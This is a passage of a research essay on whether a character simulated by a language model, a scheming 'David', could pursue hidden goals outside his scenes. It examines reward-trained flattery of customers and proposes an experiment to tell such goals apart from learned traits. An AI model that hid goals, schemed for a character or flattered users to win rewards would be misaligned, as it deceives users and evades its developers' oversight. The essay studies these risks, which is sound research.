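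Porby replies that a lack of correction doesn't create a goal. Far from the training data, a model's behaviour should become increasingly chaotic, and any agents that appear there have no apparent reason to want the same thing. For the model to pursue one goal in all these cases, an agent would already have to exist inside it and hide its purpose during training. But that agent would have been too weak to hide anything at earlier stages of its development, and training would have corrected it then.

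This reply is stronger against an agent with its own purpose than against a character the model has good reason to represent. Training doesn't penalize the model for giving David a motive when it predicts David. Anyone who argues that characters reach further through shared weights still has to explain how that motive becomes active on a prompt without him, and unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain it.

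Self-fulfilling predictions leave another gap. Suppose an employer uses a model to predict how likely Linda is to do well at an interview. If the model predicts 10%, the employer gives her a short and hostile interview, and 10% of candidates treated this way succeed. If it predicts 80%, the employer prepares her properly, and 80% succeed. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to choose the one that is better for Linda, and a bias towards David's interests would not make the predictions any less calibrated.

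Pre-training gives the model no practice at choosing between such predictions, because its outputs can't change the documents. Porby hopes a good predictor will have no preference among them, and suggests developers train for this deliberately. But developers can't tell from the usual error signal whether they have succeeded.

Reinforcement learning removes much of the protection that immediate grading provides. If a grader gives a whole text the reward R, training changes the weights in the direction

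R × Σₜ ∇ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Every token now gets credit for the final result. Suppose people in the training text use a flattering line in 10% of sales conversations, and that it leads to a sale 50% of the time, compared with 20% for a plain one. Prediction training keeps flattery at 10%. If the developer instead repeatedly retrains the model on only its successful conversations, the model learns to choose words by their results. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.5, so after four rounds the model flatters 81% of customers.

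Porby agrees that this sort of training, with distant rewards and few constraints, can produce goals that are hard to predict. But the goals that reinforcement learning strengthens should be related to the reward. They are likely to belong to the Assistant or to the system as a whole, and there is no reason why a reward for sales should help David. The best case for his influence is that training builds planning machinery for the Assistant, which the model also uses when writing other characters. That could make David better at scheming in his own scenes without giving him any influence outside them.

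The coin-flip result doesn't contradict porby's argument, which applies to pre-training, where every token is scored. The coin-flip bias appeared in the user's words, which usually aren't scored in post-training.

### What would count as goal-directed influence

A suitable test has to distinguish a goal from a trait and from a simple association. Suppose a developer trains a model on many stories in which David competes with Linda for a senior post. The model might then write an unenthusiastic reference for Linda in response to a prompt that doesn't mention David. The modelled David could be influencing the output to serve his own goal, but the model may instead have learned to associate Linda's name with disapproval.

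To distinguish between the possibilities, the prompts should include a case in which praising Linda would help David. For example, a strong reference might get her a job in another city, so she would no longer compete with him for the post he wants.

| Reference the honest manager has to write | Leaked trait | Learned dislike of Linda | Influence that serves David's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a stranger, applying for an unrelated job | Cool | Normal | Normal |
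| For Linda, applying for the post David wants | Cool | Cool | Cool |
| For Linda, applying for a job in another city | Cool | Cool | Warm |

The third row matters most, and the training stories should contain nothing like it. A second model, trained on stories in which David wants Linda to stay near him, should show the opposite pattern. The researcher would then disable the circuit that represents David's goal in his own scenes and check that the effect disappears. The researcher would also need to rule out that the model simply recognizes the story and continues it, and could do this by changing the names and describing the people only by their jobs.

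The coin flip and emergent misalignment experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closest to testing whether a modelled agent could use shared weights for its own goals. None of them tested whether the effect on an unrelated prompt changes direction when the same output would help the character's goal instead of harming it.
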